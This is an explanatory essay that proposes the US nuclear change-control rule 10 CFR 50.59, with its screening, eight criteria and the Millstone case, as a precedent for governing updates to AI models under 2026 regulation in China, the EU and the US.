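# Change control for frequently updated AI models: the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 as a precedent

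## Why changes after approval need a rule

Change control means deciding, before anyone alters a working product, who has to agree to the alteration. It matters most where an outside authority has approved the product. The approval is based on the product as it was at the time, but the product keeps changing as parts wear out, suppliers close and engineers find better methods. Nuclear power plants go through such changes for decades. In the United States, a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.59), determines which changes a plant's operator may make alone and which need prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses the country's plants.

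AI developers face a similar problem at a faster pace. Under one name, a chatbot can get new instructions and, a month later, a new underlying model, while the tests and public descriptions from its launch are not updated. The nuclear rule sorts changes by written criteria, and similar criteria might also sort changes to AI models.

### Stall or drift

If a regulator insisted on approving every change, a nuclear plant would need approval to replace a pump whose maker has gone out of business or to reword a maintenance procedure. The NRC normally waits out a 60-day notice period before formally approving a change, according to *NRC Lists Routine Nuclear Plant License Changes for Review*, PolicyRisk's summary of an NRC notice. It may act sooner if it finds that the change involves no significant hazard, or if waiting would force the plant to cut its power or shut down. Even so, a repair that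 makes the plant safer could wait in the same queue as a change that reduces its running costs.

Suppose an AI company edits its product once a week and each edit waits 60 days for approval. Eight or nine edits are then waiting at any time, and the company has tested each one on a version of the product that the edits ahead of it will change before it goes live. If users discover a phrasing that gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, the phrasing circulates while the fix waits for approval. The company would be tempted to submit its changes in one bundle, which is harder to examine than the separate changes, and it might leave some fixes unmade.

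The opposite policy is to approve the product once and leave later changes to the company. This avoids delays, but the product in use gradually departs from its approved description. In nuclear regulation, this growing gap is called licensing-basis drift. It doesn't require bad faith. Each change can be sensible, and the final product may well be better than the one the regulator approved. But the approval is no longer evidence about that product, because the analysis behind the approval covered an earlier version. If engineers compare each change only with the version just before it, ten changes that each look trivial can also add up to a large one that nobody examined as a whole.

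10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is a compromise between the two: the operator first decides whether a change needs approval. It may go ahead without the NRC if the change requires no alteration to the operating limits attached to the licence and meets none of eight listed criteria for prior approval. The operator has to write down why the change needs no approval, keep the record, and send the NRC a brief description of such changes at least every 24 months.

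NRC staff (1997) described the rule as a threshold that determines when the agency must review a change before it is made, "rather than a safety or acceptability test". The rule may therefore require approval for a harmless change or allow an unwise one without it.

### The parts of a nuclear approval

An operating licence is the legal permission to run a particular plant. The company that holds it, the licensee, must apply 50.59 to its own changes. Technical specifications attached to the licence limit how the licensee may run the plant, for example by setting how much of the emergency equipment must be in working order.

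Most of the detail is in the safety analysis report, which the company submits to the NRC and must keep up to date. The report describes the plant's structures, systems and components, states what they must be able to do, and contains the analyses showing that they will do it. It also covers procedures, including the actions the analyses assume operators will take and how quickly. When the company applies 50.59, it compares the proposed change with this report.

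The licensing basis is broader than the safety analysis report, which is its largest part. It includes all the descriptions, analyses, limits and commitments on which the approval rests. The NRC's newer reactor rules use the phrase "licensing-basis information" and have licensees evaluate changes to programs and organizations as well as to equipment. A plant can therefore depart from what was approved even if its equipment stays the same.

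A license amendment is the regulator's formal approval of a change to the licensed plant. According to the NRC's account of the rule, a licensee must obtain an amendment before making any change that meets any of the criteria or alters the technical specifications. This is similar to a rule that lets a homeowner repaint a bedroom without asking but requires consent to remove a supporting wall, which works only if someone has a drawing that shows which walls hold up the roof.

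Beyond reactors, sites that store spent nuclear fuel already have comparable provisions, as the NRC noted in the Federal Register (1999) when it revised the rule.

### What can change in an AI product

An AI product has several parts, and more than one company can usually change it. For example, a pharmacy chain might offer a chat assistant on its website that runs on a large language model rented from a developer.

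The bottom layer is the base weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training a model on a huge body of text. Changing this layer means a new round of that training, after which the assistant might be able to answer questions about a medicine that came on the market last spring. The developer then trains the model further to be helpful and polite and to refuse to do certain things. It can repeat this later training whenever it likes, for example to remove long opening apologies within a month of customers complaining about them. The pharmacy may also order a fine-tune, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. For example, it might supply ten thousand old exchanges between its staff and the public to train the assistant in the house style.

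Other changes involve no retraining. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and one employee can change it in a minute by adding a line that forbids the assistant to quote prices. Safety filters are separate programs that check incoming and outgoing messages and block some of them. A developer may loosen a filter that has blocked too many honest questions about overdoses. Changes can also be made to the serving software, which runs the model on the developer's computers. For example, the developer may save money by rounding off the weights to use less memory, which can change a few answers about doses.

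A product name may come to refer to a different model. If the pharmacy's code calls the developer's standard model and the developer replaces that model with a successor, the pharmacy's assistant changes even though the pharmacy has changed nothing. This is called version succession. A change to the model or its serving software that the developer does not tell users about is called a silent update.

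Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) treat this as an ordinary hazard in *AI Assurance*, a guide to testing such systems from the consultancy Thoughtworks. They warn that a system that passes its tests today may fail them tomorrow because the provider has quietly updated the underlying model. They want companies to keep prompts under version control, as programmers do with code, and to test them again whenever the model changes. They also show why the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. A new prompt may improve nine answers in ten and make some of the rest worse. Many products also look up documents when they answer, so a new leaflet in the pharmacy's folder changes the answers too.

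The nuclear rule is an awkward fit for the pharmacy's assistant because it assumes that one licensee is responsible for the whole plant. The pharmacy controls the system prompt, the leaflets and the fine-tuning data, while the developer controls the weights, the serving software and when a new version replaces the old one. Neither sees everything the other does. Before anyone could apply a change test to the assistant, someone would have to decide which of them is responsible for the test.

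### Which of the rule's foundations exist for AI

The nuclear rule depends on a licence that the regulator can amend, a reference document to compare changes with, and a regulator to review the changes a company may not approve alone. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China each lack at least one of these for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different kinds of task).

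China comes closest to having such a rule. A company that offers generative AI to the public there has to file the service with the cyberspace authorities or, if it merely calls a model that someone else has filed, register its application with the local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗* ("Has your company filed its AI?") explains that a filing generally covers the model's origin, training data, capabilities and safety measures. The filing is therefore a rough reference document. Ordinary prompts, document look-up and output formats usually don't affect a filing, while substantial fine-tuning that gives the company a model of its own may require a new one. The public rules set no numerical line between the two kinds of change. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies from the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, adds that giving old software a chat or summary function may trigger duties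 for that function alone.

Yet the filings seem to change very little. The Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications by 31 October, but only one service that changed its filing details in September and October. Many updates may not need reporting, so the figure doesn't prove a breach. But it is hard to believe that only one service in more than a thousand changed in any way that mattered in two months, and drift begins when a product changes but its filing does not.

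In the EU, developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission and ensure that the models are safe and secure, according to a Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides, as the law firm Steptoe explains. That decision determines which duties apply, not whether the developer may sell the model. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, notification is meant to help the Commission's AI Office anticipate what is coming to market.

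California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and review it at least once a year. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, but no step at which the state approves anything. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

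At the federal level, law and practice differ. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

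The Center for American Progress describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with that think tank, also calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The critics have the stronger argument, at least for the most capable models, because a company that has seen a competitor's product disappear for lack of government goodwill will treat a request as an order.

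But even if this is a licence in all but name, it gives a company only a yes or no about a release, without the agreed description that a rule like 50.59 needs for measuring next month's change against. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and kept it private. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the open questions. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* found it unclear which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, and found no thresholds for deciding that a company has broken them. The legal basis is also thin, because a mandatory permit would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out, and the order invoked none.

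In September the heads of the largest AI firms signed an accord with the president that provides for internal controls and outside audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

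Congress may yet create a real licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would license the independent bodies that check the models, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), its sponsor. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Pramila Jayapal has gone further and proposed federal charters for AI companies, similar to bank charters, but she has not yet introduced a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

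A closer parallel to 50.59, so far only a scholar's proposal, comes from administrative law and concerns the government's own use of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that each agency keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in an official action, recording the system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update to the system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies, so that the agency has to go through a fresh legal process. The dossier would correspond to the safety analysis report, and the trigger to the criteria in 50.59.

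AI developers could adopt part of the nuclear scheme even without a licence. 50.59 sorts changes and sends some of them to an authority that can refuse them. A developer could begin sorting now, since this needs only a written test and an accurate reference document, which could be its own published safety report. Refusal needs an outside body whose consent the developer must have before going ahead, and no statute in the United States or the EU yet gives any body that role for the release of a general-purpose model.

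## How 10 CFR 50.59 decides which plant changes need approval

A licensee applies 50.59 in three steps. It first checks whether another rule already governs the proposed change. If none does, it does a screening, a quick check of whether the change could affect anything the safety analysis relies on. If it could, the licensee does an evaluation, a written comparison of the change with eight criteria, and needs a license amendment if the change meets any of them. The licensee's own staff do all of this work, and NRC inspectors can review it afterwards.

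### From "unreviewed safety question" to "minimal increase"

The rule dates from 1962, and the regulator revised some of its criteria in 1968. For the next three decades, a licensee needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already covered in the safety analysis report, might make a new type of accident or malfunction possible, or reduced a margin of safety on which a technical specification was based.

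The word "may" caused trouble because "may be increased", read strictly, covers any increase, even one too small to measure. The industry wrote a guide in 1989 with a more relaxed reading, and many licensees based their procedures on it. NRC staff thought the guide's process was generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because its treatment of increases in probability and consequences did not match the wording of the rule. The disagreement lasted for years and reached a crisis in 1996, during the scandal over Millstone, a Connecticut plant that no longer matched its safety report.

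The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote in its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) that the strict reading also led companies to request amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant. Companies gave up on some beneficial changes once they learned that these would need approval, according to the guide. NEI had an obvious interest in a looser rule, but the regulator agreed with it. In the preamble to its 1999 revision of the rule, the NRC wrote that strict interpretation had brought "significant burden to the industry with no clear safety benefits".

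The 1999 revision replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because the phrase led people to confuse whether a change is safe with whether the NRC has to approve it. The rule answers only the second question. A licensee has to satisfy itself that a change is safe before it applies 50.59. A new safety system might make the plant much safer overall and still need an amendment because it makes one failure slightly more likely.

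A licensee whose change needs approval can cancel it, redesign it until it no longer meets any criterion, or apply for a license amendment. The 1999 preamble allows the licensee to build and test the change while it waits for the amendment, as long as neither the installation nor the testing itself needs approval, but the licensee bears the risk that the NRC will refuse. One plant replaced part of a safety system with equipment that included a diesel-driven pump, and housed most of it in a new, separate building. The company built and tested the installation under 50.59 and connected it to the plant only after the amendment arrived.

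### Does another rule govern the change?

A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment, so the licensee can skip the eight criteria for that part of the work. Other regulations have their own procedures for changing emergency plans, security plans and quality assurance programs. Most plants also have a licence condition that lets them change their fire protection program as long as the change doesn't impair their ability to shut down safely in a fire. In all these cases the more specific procedure replaces 50.59, so nobody has to review the same change twice.

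A single project can fall under several procedures. Suppose a company reroutes some piping and also resets the values at which the plant's protection system triggers. If those values are in the technical specifications, the company needs a license amendment to change them and applies 50.59 to the piping.

Maintenance also has its own rule, and a licensee might be tempted to classify other changes as maintenance. Taking a pump apart and reassembling it is maintenance. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for its inspectors, suggests asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. If a temporary alteration made for maintenance is likely to stay in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is at power, the licensee must apply 50.59 to it. While the industry was drafting its guide, NRC staff objected that a company might install a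 new type of fuel and call it maintenance on the reactor core. Pietrangelo (1999), then NEI's director of licensing, replied with revised wording under which a new fuel design does not count as maintenance.

### Screening

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee makes a change when it alters, adds or removes something in the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. A design function is, roughly, something the safety analysis relies on equipment to do, or something that supports that role. For example, if an operator now starts a pump by hand that used to start automatically, the method of control has changed even though the pump is the same.

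In practice, a change goes on to evaluation only if it has a harmful effect. Under the inspectors' guide, a change has a harmful effect if it reduces the capability, performance or reliability of equipment, or if it goes outside the range that the safety analyses cover. A licensee that cannot rule out a harmful effect must do the evaluation.

Two of NEI's examples show that the size of a change matters much less than whether it affects what the safety analysis assumes. In the first, a plant wants to move its operators from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so they would make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. This change needs a full evaluation because the safety analysis report assumes that a broken high-energy pipe could go unnoticed for four hours before an operator on rounds found it. In the second, a plant gives someone other than the shift supervisor the job of authorizing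 releases of radioactive liquid. The report names the supervisor, but the change screens out because no safety analysis depends on who authorizes the releases.

The same logic applies to hardware. A company may replace one type of drain valve with another that leaks less, and screen the change out, because the valve's function in the analysis is to keep the system sealed when closed. But removing the lock from a valve that the report describes as locked shut requires an evaluation, even if the valve stays closed, because the company would then be relying on a procedure instead of a lock.

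Indirect effects are harder to find, so screening needs somebody who understands how the plant's parts affect each other. The report may never mention a pump's bearings, but if new bearings could reduce the pump's output, the licensee must treat them as a change to the pump. Extra heat from equipment with no safety role can overload a cooling system that also serves safety equipment. The NRC therefore warns its inspectors that a licensee may miss such effects if it only searches the report for the part's name.

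The rule covers changes to calculations as well as equipment. The 1999 preamble explains why with an example. A licensee rewrites an analysis so that the plant appears to need less cooling, and updates its report to match. Later it installs a weaker pump and concludes that it doesn't need approval because the pump meets the revised requirement. Each step looks harmless when compared with the documents current at the time. The NRC prevents this by treating the rewritten analysis as a change in its own right.

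### The eight criteria

A change that isn't screened out is evaluated against eight criteria, listed in plain words in the table. The figures for "minimal" are from NEI.

| Group | The licensee needs approval if the change would | What it may do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | make an accident covered in the report more than minimally more frequent | raise the frequency by up to 10%, or leave it below one in a million per year |
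| Likelihood | make a malfunction of safety-relevant equipment more than minimally more likely | up to double the likelihood, usually for a single component |
| Consequences | more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident covered in the report | use up to 10% of the remaining margin to the regulatory limit, subject to a lower guideline for some accidents |
| Consequences | more than minimally increase the radiation dose from a malfunction covered in the report | the same as for accidents |
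| New kinds of event | create the possibility of an accident of a different type | add a new cause of an accident the report already covers |
| New kinds of event | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | add a new way to fail, if the report already covers the result |
| Fuel-barrier limits | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | move closer to the limit |
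| Methods of analysis | depart from a method that the report uses to show the plant is safe | use a method that gives stricter or essentially the same results, or one the NRC has approved for the purpose |

The licensee has to pass every row separately, so it cannot offset a more frequent accident with a new filter that would reduce the dose. This makes the evaluation cruder than an overall estimate of risk, so a change that improves safety on balance can still need approval.

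The criteria on new kinds of event cover accidents and malfunctions that nobody considered when the plant was licensed. An accident counts only if it is about as likely as those already in the report, so a company need not analyze every combination of independent failures. A malfunction counts only if its result differs from those already analyzed. A new pump may fail in a way the old one could not, but if the result is a pump that doesn't run, and the analysis already allows for that, the criterion isn't met. The company still has to check whether the new way of failing makes failure more likely.

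The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. There is no allowance for minimal changes here, and a company needs approval to move the limit even in the cautious direction. NEI gives the example of an owner who finds corrosion in a containment designed for a pressure of 55 pounds per square inch. A new calculation supports only 48. Lowering the design pressure to 48 is prudent, but the company needs an amendment because it is altering a basic feature of the design.

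The criterion on methods covers changes to the calculations behind the safety case. Suppose the containment limit is 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and the existing method predicts a peak of 45 psi in the worst accident. If a refined method predicts 48 psi, the company may adopt it without approval, since the higher figure leaves less room for later changes. If it predicts 40 psi, the company needs approval, because it could use the extra 5 psi of apparent margin to justify weaker equipment, although the plant itself had not improved. An AI developer that replaced a hard safety test with an easier one would gain apparent margin in the same way.

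A licensee doesn't need review to switch to a method the NRC has already approved for the same use, but it has to adopt the whole method with all its conditions. Combining the convenient parts of an old and a new method counts as a revision, which needs review unless its results are stricter or essentially the same. The 1999 preamble calls control of methods essential because the other criteria had become more lenient.

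### How much is minimal

The rule itself contains none of these numbers. The preamble gives one for doses but not for accident frequency, and it describes "no more than minimal" as a qualitative standard. A change is clearly too large if it moves an accident into a more frequent class, for example from "not expected during the life of the plant" to "expected once". A change that keeps the accident in the same class can still be too large, because the classes are broad.

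NEI filled the gap with the 10% figure for accident frequency and the factor of two for malfunctions, taking both from a 1998 NRC report on ways to bring risk estimates into the rule. NEI's final draft of February 2000 includes both figures. In *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the NRC accepted NEI's revised November version as one way to comply and left companies free to propose others.

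For malfunctions, NRC staff questioned which equipment the factor of two applies to. Commenting on an earlier NEI draft, they called the figure reasonable for a component. But if a company changed a circuit breaker on an emergency diesel generator, they asked, would the doubling apply to the breaker, the diesel, the group of safety equipment it powers or the plant's whole electrical supply? The choice matters because a breaker that fails twice as often may hardly affect the whole supply. NEI's later draft applies the factor at the level of the change, so for a change to a component, the doubling applies to that component. It adds that doubling the failure rate of the whole emergency power system would probably raise the frequency of a total loss of power by more than 10%, so the change would fail the accident criterion anyway.

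Most evaluations involve no such calculation. The engineers judge whether there is a "discernible" increase that they can attribute to the change. If the uncertainty is so large that nobody can reasonably conclude that the frequency has risen, NEI's guide treats the effect as negligible, and the change passes. At the screening stage, a company that cannot rule out harm has to continue to evaluation, but during evaluation, doubt about whether the likelihood has increased counts in the company's favor. That is tolerable for pumps and valves with decades of failure records, though it would be much less tolerable for a product whose failure rates nobody has measured well.

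The dose criterion has the most exact arithmetic. In the preamble's examples, the regulations allow a thyroid dose of 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) at the edge of the site after an accident. The NRC's review guidelines set lower figures for some accidents, such as 75 rem when workers damage fuel while handling it. An increase is minimal if it takes up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the resulting dose stays within the guideline.

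Suppose the current figure for the fuel accident is 50 rem and a change would raise it to 70. The current figure is 250 rem below the 300 rem limit, so the company may add up to 10% of that gap, or 25 rem. Because 70 is also below the guideline of 75, the company may make the change without approval. At a plant with a current figure of 25 rem, the gap is 275 rem and the allowance is 27.5. A change that raises the dose to 65 rem therefore needs approval, although the result is lower than at the first plant. The allowance is very small near the limit. The limit for control room operators is 5 rem to the whole body, so if the calculated dose is 4 rem, the company may add only 0.1. A draft supplement to the guide, NEI (2011), repeats the 10% test for newer reactor designs.

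### A baseline that moves

Each allowance starts from the plant as it is now. The licensee compares a change with the safety analysis report as updated, including revisions made since it last sent the NRC a new version. The 1999 preamble states that licensees judge a proposed change against the existing facility, not the one in the original report. Otherwise, an engineer might compare a new motor with the description of a pump that the plant scrapped ten years ago, which would not show whether the motor suits the present pump.

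But successive allowances compound. If a company makes seven changes that each raise the frequency of the same accident by 10%, each increase is minimal, but together they nearly double the frequency (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Three changes that each double a component's likelihood of failure raise that likelihood eightfold.

The allowance for dose increases works differently because it shrinks with each increase. A change that takes 10% of the remaining margin leaves 90% of it, so ten such changes leave about 35% (0.9^10). A plant that starts at 25 rem, with a limit of 300 rem and no lower guideline for the accident in question, could reach about 204 rem in ten steps without approval. It would never pass 300 rem, however many steps it took. A lower guideline, where one applies, stops the sequence much earlier. With a guideline of 75 rem, the same plant could take one full step, to 52.5 rem, and only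 part of the next.

Unlike the dose test, the 10% test for frequency has no built-in ceiling. Other requirements do limit the total increase. The company must still meet design codes and the technical specifications, and it may not move an accident into a more frequent class. It also cannot change the barrier limits or the methods without the NRC's agreement. But none of the eight criteria requires a comparison with the plant the regulator originally approved. And because engineers settle most frequency questions by judgment, a series of small increases might never be expressed as numbers that someone could multiply together.

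When the NRC proposed the dose test, companies complained about the opposite effect. Suppose a plant installs better filters and its calculated dose falls from 60 rem to 20. The allowed increase is now 28 rem, a tenth of the gap between 20 and 300. A later change that brought the dose back to 60 would be a 40 rem increase, so the company would need approval to return to a dose the NRC had already accepted. Updating the baseline makes past improvements the new standard, much as it does past deteriorations.

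How a licensee groups changes for evaluation also matters. NEI's guidance lets a licensee evaluate several changes together if they depend on each other, as when a larger pump needs more cooling water, or if they jointly address one design or operating problem. The licensee must evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if they happen at the same time. The NRC was concerned that a licensee could combine a change that adds safety margin with an unrelated one that removes it, making the total look harmless.

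Splitting can help a company too. Two successive increases of 10% compound to 21%, which would need approval as one change, but each passes alone if they really are independent. NEI says that linked changes "can be evaluated together", which permits combining them but does not clearly require it. The rule's defence against artificial splitting therefore depends on the engineer who defines the project and on an inspector noticing the split.

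### One change from start to finish

The preamble has an example that can be followed through every step. In many reactors, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water. If the normal supply fails, auxiliary feedwater pumps replace it. In the example, a plant's safety analysis report states that these pumps deliver 700 gallons a minute, but a test shows that they now deliver only 500. The earlier accident analysis had found that 500 would be enough, and the company would like to keep the pumps as they are.

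The example assumes that no technical specification or other rule governs the flow. If the company repaired the pumps to deliver 700 gallons, it would be restoring the plant to its described condition, and 50.59 would not apply. Accepting 500 is a change, even without any work on the equipment. At screening, the company finds that this change harms a design function, because it reduces the pumps' ability to do what the analysis relies on them to do. The change therefore needs an evaluation.

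Most of the evaluation concerns the fuel-barrier limits. When less water reaches the steam generators, they remove less heat from the reactor's cooling system, so the water there gets hotter and its pressure rises. The company has to calculate the new peak pressure in each relevant accident and compare it with the design limit. Using the same method as before, it confirms that 500 gallons is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. If it had needed a new method to get that result, it might have had to submit the analysis for approval.

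The preamble assumes that the change meets none of the other criteria, but a real evaluation would have to explain why. The change shouldn't make accidents more frequent, because these pumps respond to accidents and don't normally start them. The likelihood of a malfunction is harder to assess. A pump that has lost more than a quarter of its output may be wearing out, and the company would need to know the cause before it could argue that the pump is no more likely to stop altogether. The company would also have to show that the lower flow does not increase doses by causing a larger release, and that the report already covers what would happen if the weakened pumps failed.

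If all the answers hold, the company keeps its pumps, records the evaluation and changes the figure in the safety analysis report from 700 to 500, without needing an amendment. If the flow later drops to 480, for example, the company will compare the new figure with 500. The report no longer includes the 200 gallons that the plant once had to spare, and the regulator learns of this afterward through a summary.

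### Records, reports and missing totals

The NRC doesn't accept a checklist as the written evaluation. NEI advises writing enough for another knowledgeable reviewer to reach the same conclusion, and warns against merely restating each criterion in the negative. The company keeps records of plant changes until its licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years.

The company's 24-month report to the NRC leaves out every change that screened out. The rule does not require records of screenings, but companies keep them under their quality assurance programs, and inspectors can ask for them. A wrong decision at screening, the quickest step, is therefore the least likely to reach the NRC.

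This gap also makes it hard to tell how much work the rule saves. The 24-month reports can show how many evaluations a plant completed, and amendments go through the NRC, but neither gives the number of screenings. NEI's guide mentions "numerous insignificant changes" under the old rule but gives no annual totals for a plant. Without the number of screenings, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its changes it makes without NRC approval, or check whether that share has been growing.

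## Millstone, 1995–1999: a plant that no longer matched its safety report

Under 10 CFR 50.59, screening, evaluation and record-keeping begin when somebody recognizes a change. At Millstone Unit 1, one of three reactors on a site in Waterford, Connecticut, that first step failed. For about 17 years the licensee, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, refueled the reactor in a way that its safety analysis report did not cover, and never applied the rule to the difference. The case became a public controversy in 1995 and led to the 1999 revision of the rule.

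### Refueling ahead of the analysis

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, a great deal at first and then steadily less. To refuel Unit 1, crews moved fuel from the reactor into the spent-fuel pool, where a cooling system had to remove the heat. The heat load depended on how much fuel they moved and how long after shutdown they started.

The safety analysis report covered two cases. In the normal case, crews moved part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's heat exchangers could provide enough cooling. In the "abnormal" case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the shutdown cooling system was also needed. Actual refuelings usually matched neither case. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the company began moving the whole core before 250 hours had passed at ten refuelings between 1974 and 1991,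 and before 150 hours at seven of those. The first of the ten was the unit's second refueling, within four years of the plant's opening.

At most of these refuelings, the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers could remove. The crews connected the shutdown cooling system to remove the rest, and from 1980 to 1991 they did so without a written procedure. The pool never exceeded its design limit of 150 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody had calculated in advance that it wouldn't, a calculation that an evaluation under 50.59 would have required.

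The company broke the rule by starting the offloads early, not by moving the whole core. The NRC decided that the word "abnormal" did not commit the company to doing full-core offloads rarely, and the agency encouraged them as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns. The company had an obvious reason to start early, because waiting 250 hours instead of 150 meant about four more days without electricity to sell.

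The company had a good opportunity to notice the mismatch in June 1988, when it applied for a license amendment to store more fuel in the pool. It supported the application with heat calculations for the two cases in the safety report, but nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether crews really refueled that way. Eight days earlier, the company had told NRC staff at a meeting that it moved the full core, so the agency knew how much fuel the crews moved, but apparently not how soon after shutdown.

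Part of the reason this went on for so long is that different people worked from different documents. Hugh Thompson, then acting head of the NRC's staff, describes a similar problem at other plants in his *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997). Many plants' technical specifications set a minimum wait before crews could move fuel, to limit the radiation released if they dropped some. That wait could be much shorter than the one in the heat analysis, and the specifications usually set no limit for the pool's cooling. A crew could follow the technical specifications at every refueling and still depart from the safety analysis report. AI companies could fail in the same way, since an employee who edits a system prompt may never have read the safety report that the edit makes out of date.

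### An objection and an amendment

The question came up inside the company in June 1992, and in October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the pool might have overheated during full-core offloads. It described a hypothetical case in which crews began offloading after 150 hours, but left out the seven refuelings at which they had begun sooner. The NRC recorded a violation in 1994 but took no formal action. It later wrote that it would have been tougher if it had known the extent of the problem.

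In July 1995 the company applied for an amendment that would make full-core offloads a normal part of refueling. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC in August to refuse it. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*).

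The company shut the reactor down on 4 November. Four days later, NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant, where they declined to discuss the company's past conduct because investigations were under way. On 9 November the NRC (1995) announced that it had approved the practice, with new safeguards. By 19 November crews had emptied the core while NRC inspectors tracked the work. The amendment approving the practice also required the company to correct its safety analysis report, according to a letter from the NRC (1996) to a local resident.

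The staff had checked the heat analysis independently, but the approval still looked bad because the agency had granted the request that the petitioners wanted it to refuse, and had done so before anyone finished investigating their charges. Three weeks later, the NRC's chairman told Senator Joseph Lieberman that the agency's Inspector General had found that regional staff knew about the full-core offloads. The Inspector General's December report was titled *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*.

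The petitioners accused the company of deliberate deceit, but in 1999 the NRC found only "careless disregard" of its requirements. The evidence seems to support the NRC's finding. The company would hardly have described full-core offloads to its regulator in 1988 if it had been trying to conceal them, but it would have checked the times if it had taken its safety analysis report seriously.

### The wider mismatches

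The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) describes many more departures from the licensing basis, found in inspections of all three units from October 1995 to December 1996. When the company modified Unit 1's pool in 1978 and 1988, the work instructions left out small holes in the return piping that were meant to stop water from siphoning out. The unit ran without the holes until the company noticed in 1995. At Unit 2, engineers justified a temporary alteration to a cooling-water tank with a calculation that used wrong bolt dimensions and omitted some earthquake loads. The installation also relied on ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design.

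Unit 2's hydrogen monitors are the clearest example of how the plant drifted in stages. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the company committed to having monitors for hydrogen in the containment working within 30 minutes of the start of emergency cooling. In 1984 it told the NRC it couldn't, because pressure in the containment would stay too high for about three hours. It later replaced the steam generators, which raised the peak pressure, and the wait grew to 24 hours.

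The company's own auditors had reported some of the weaknesses, but managers responded slowly or not at all. At a meeting with the NRC in December 1996, the company admitted the violations under discussion and acknowledged that it had concentrated on justifying deficiencies when it should have corrected them. The company had also discriminated against some employees who raised concerns, and the NRC had fined it three times since 1993 for doing so.

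In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, about half of it for failing to correct known problems. Another $500,000 was for poor engineering, which included failing to keep the plant as licensed and failing to update the safety analysis report. The rest was for violations of the technical specifications ($500,000) and quality-assurance failures ($100,000). The 1999 notice about early refueling added no fine because most of those violations were too old to fine and the company had by then replaced nearly all of the managers responsible.

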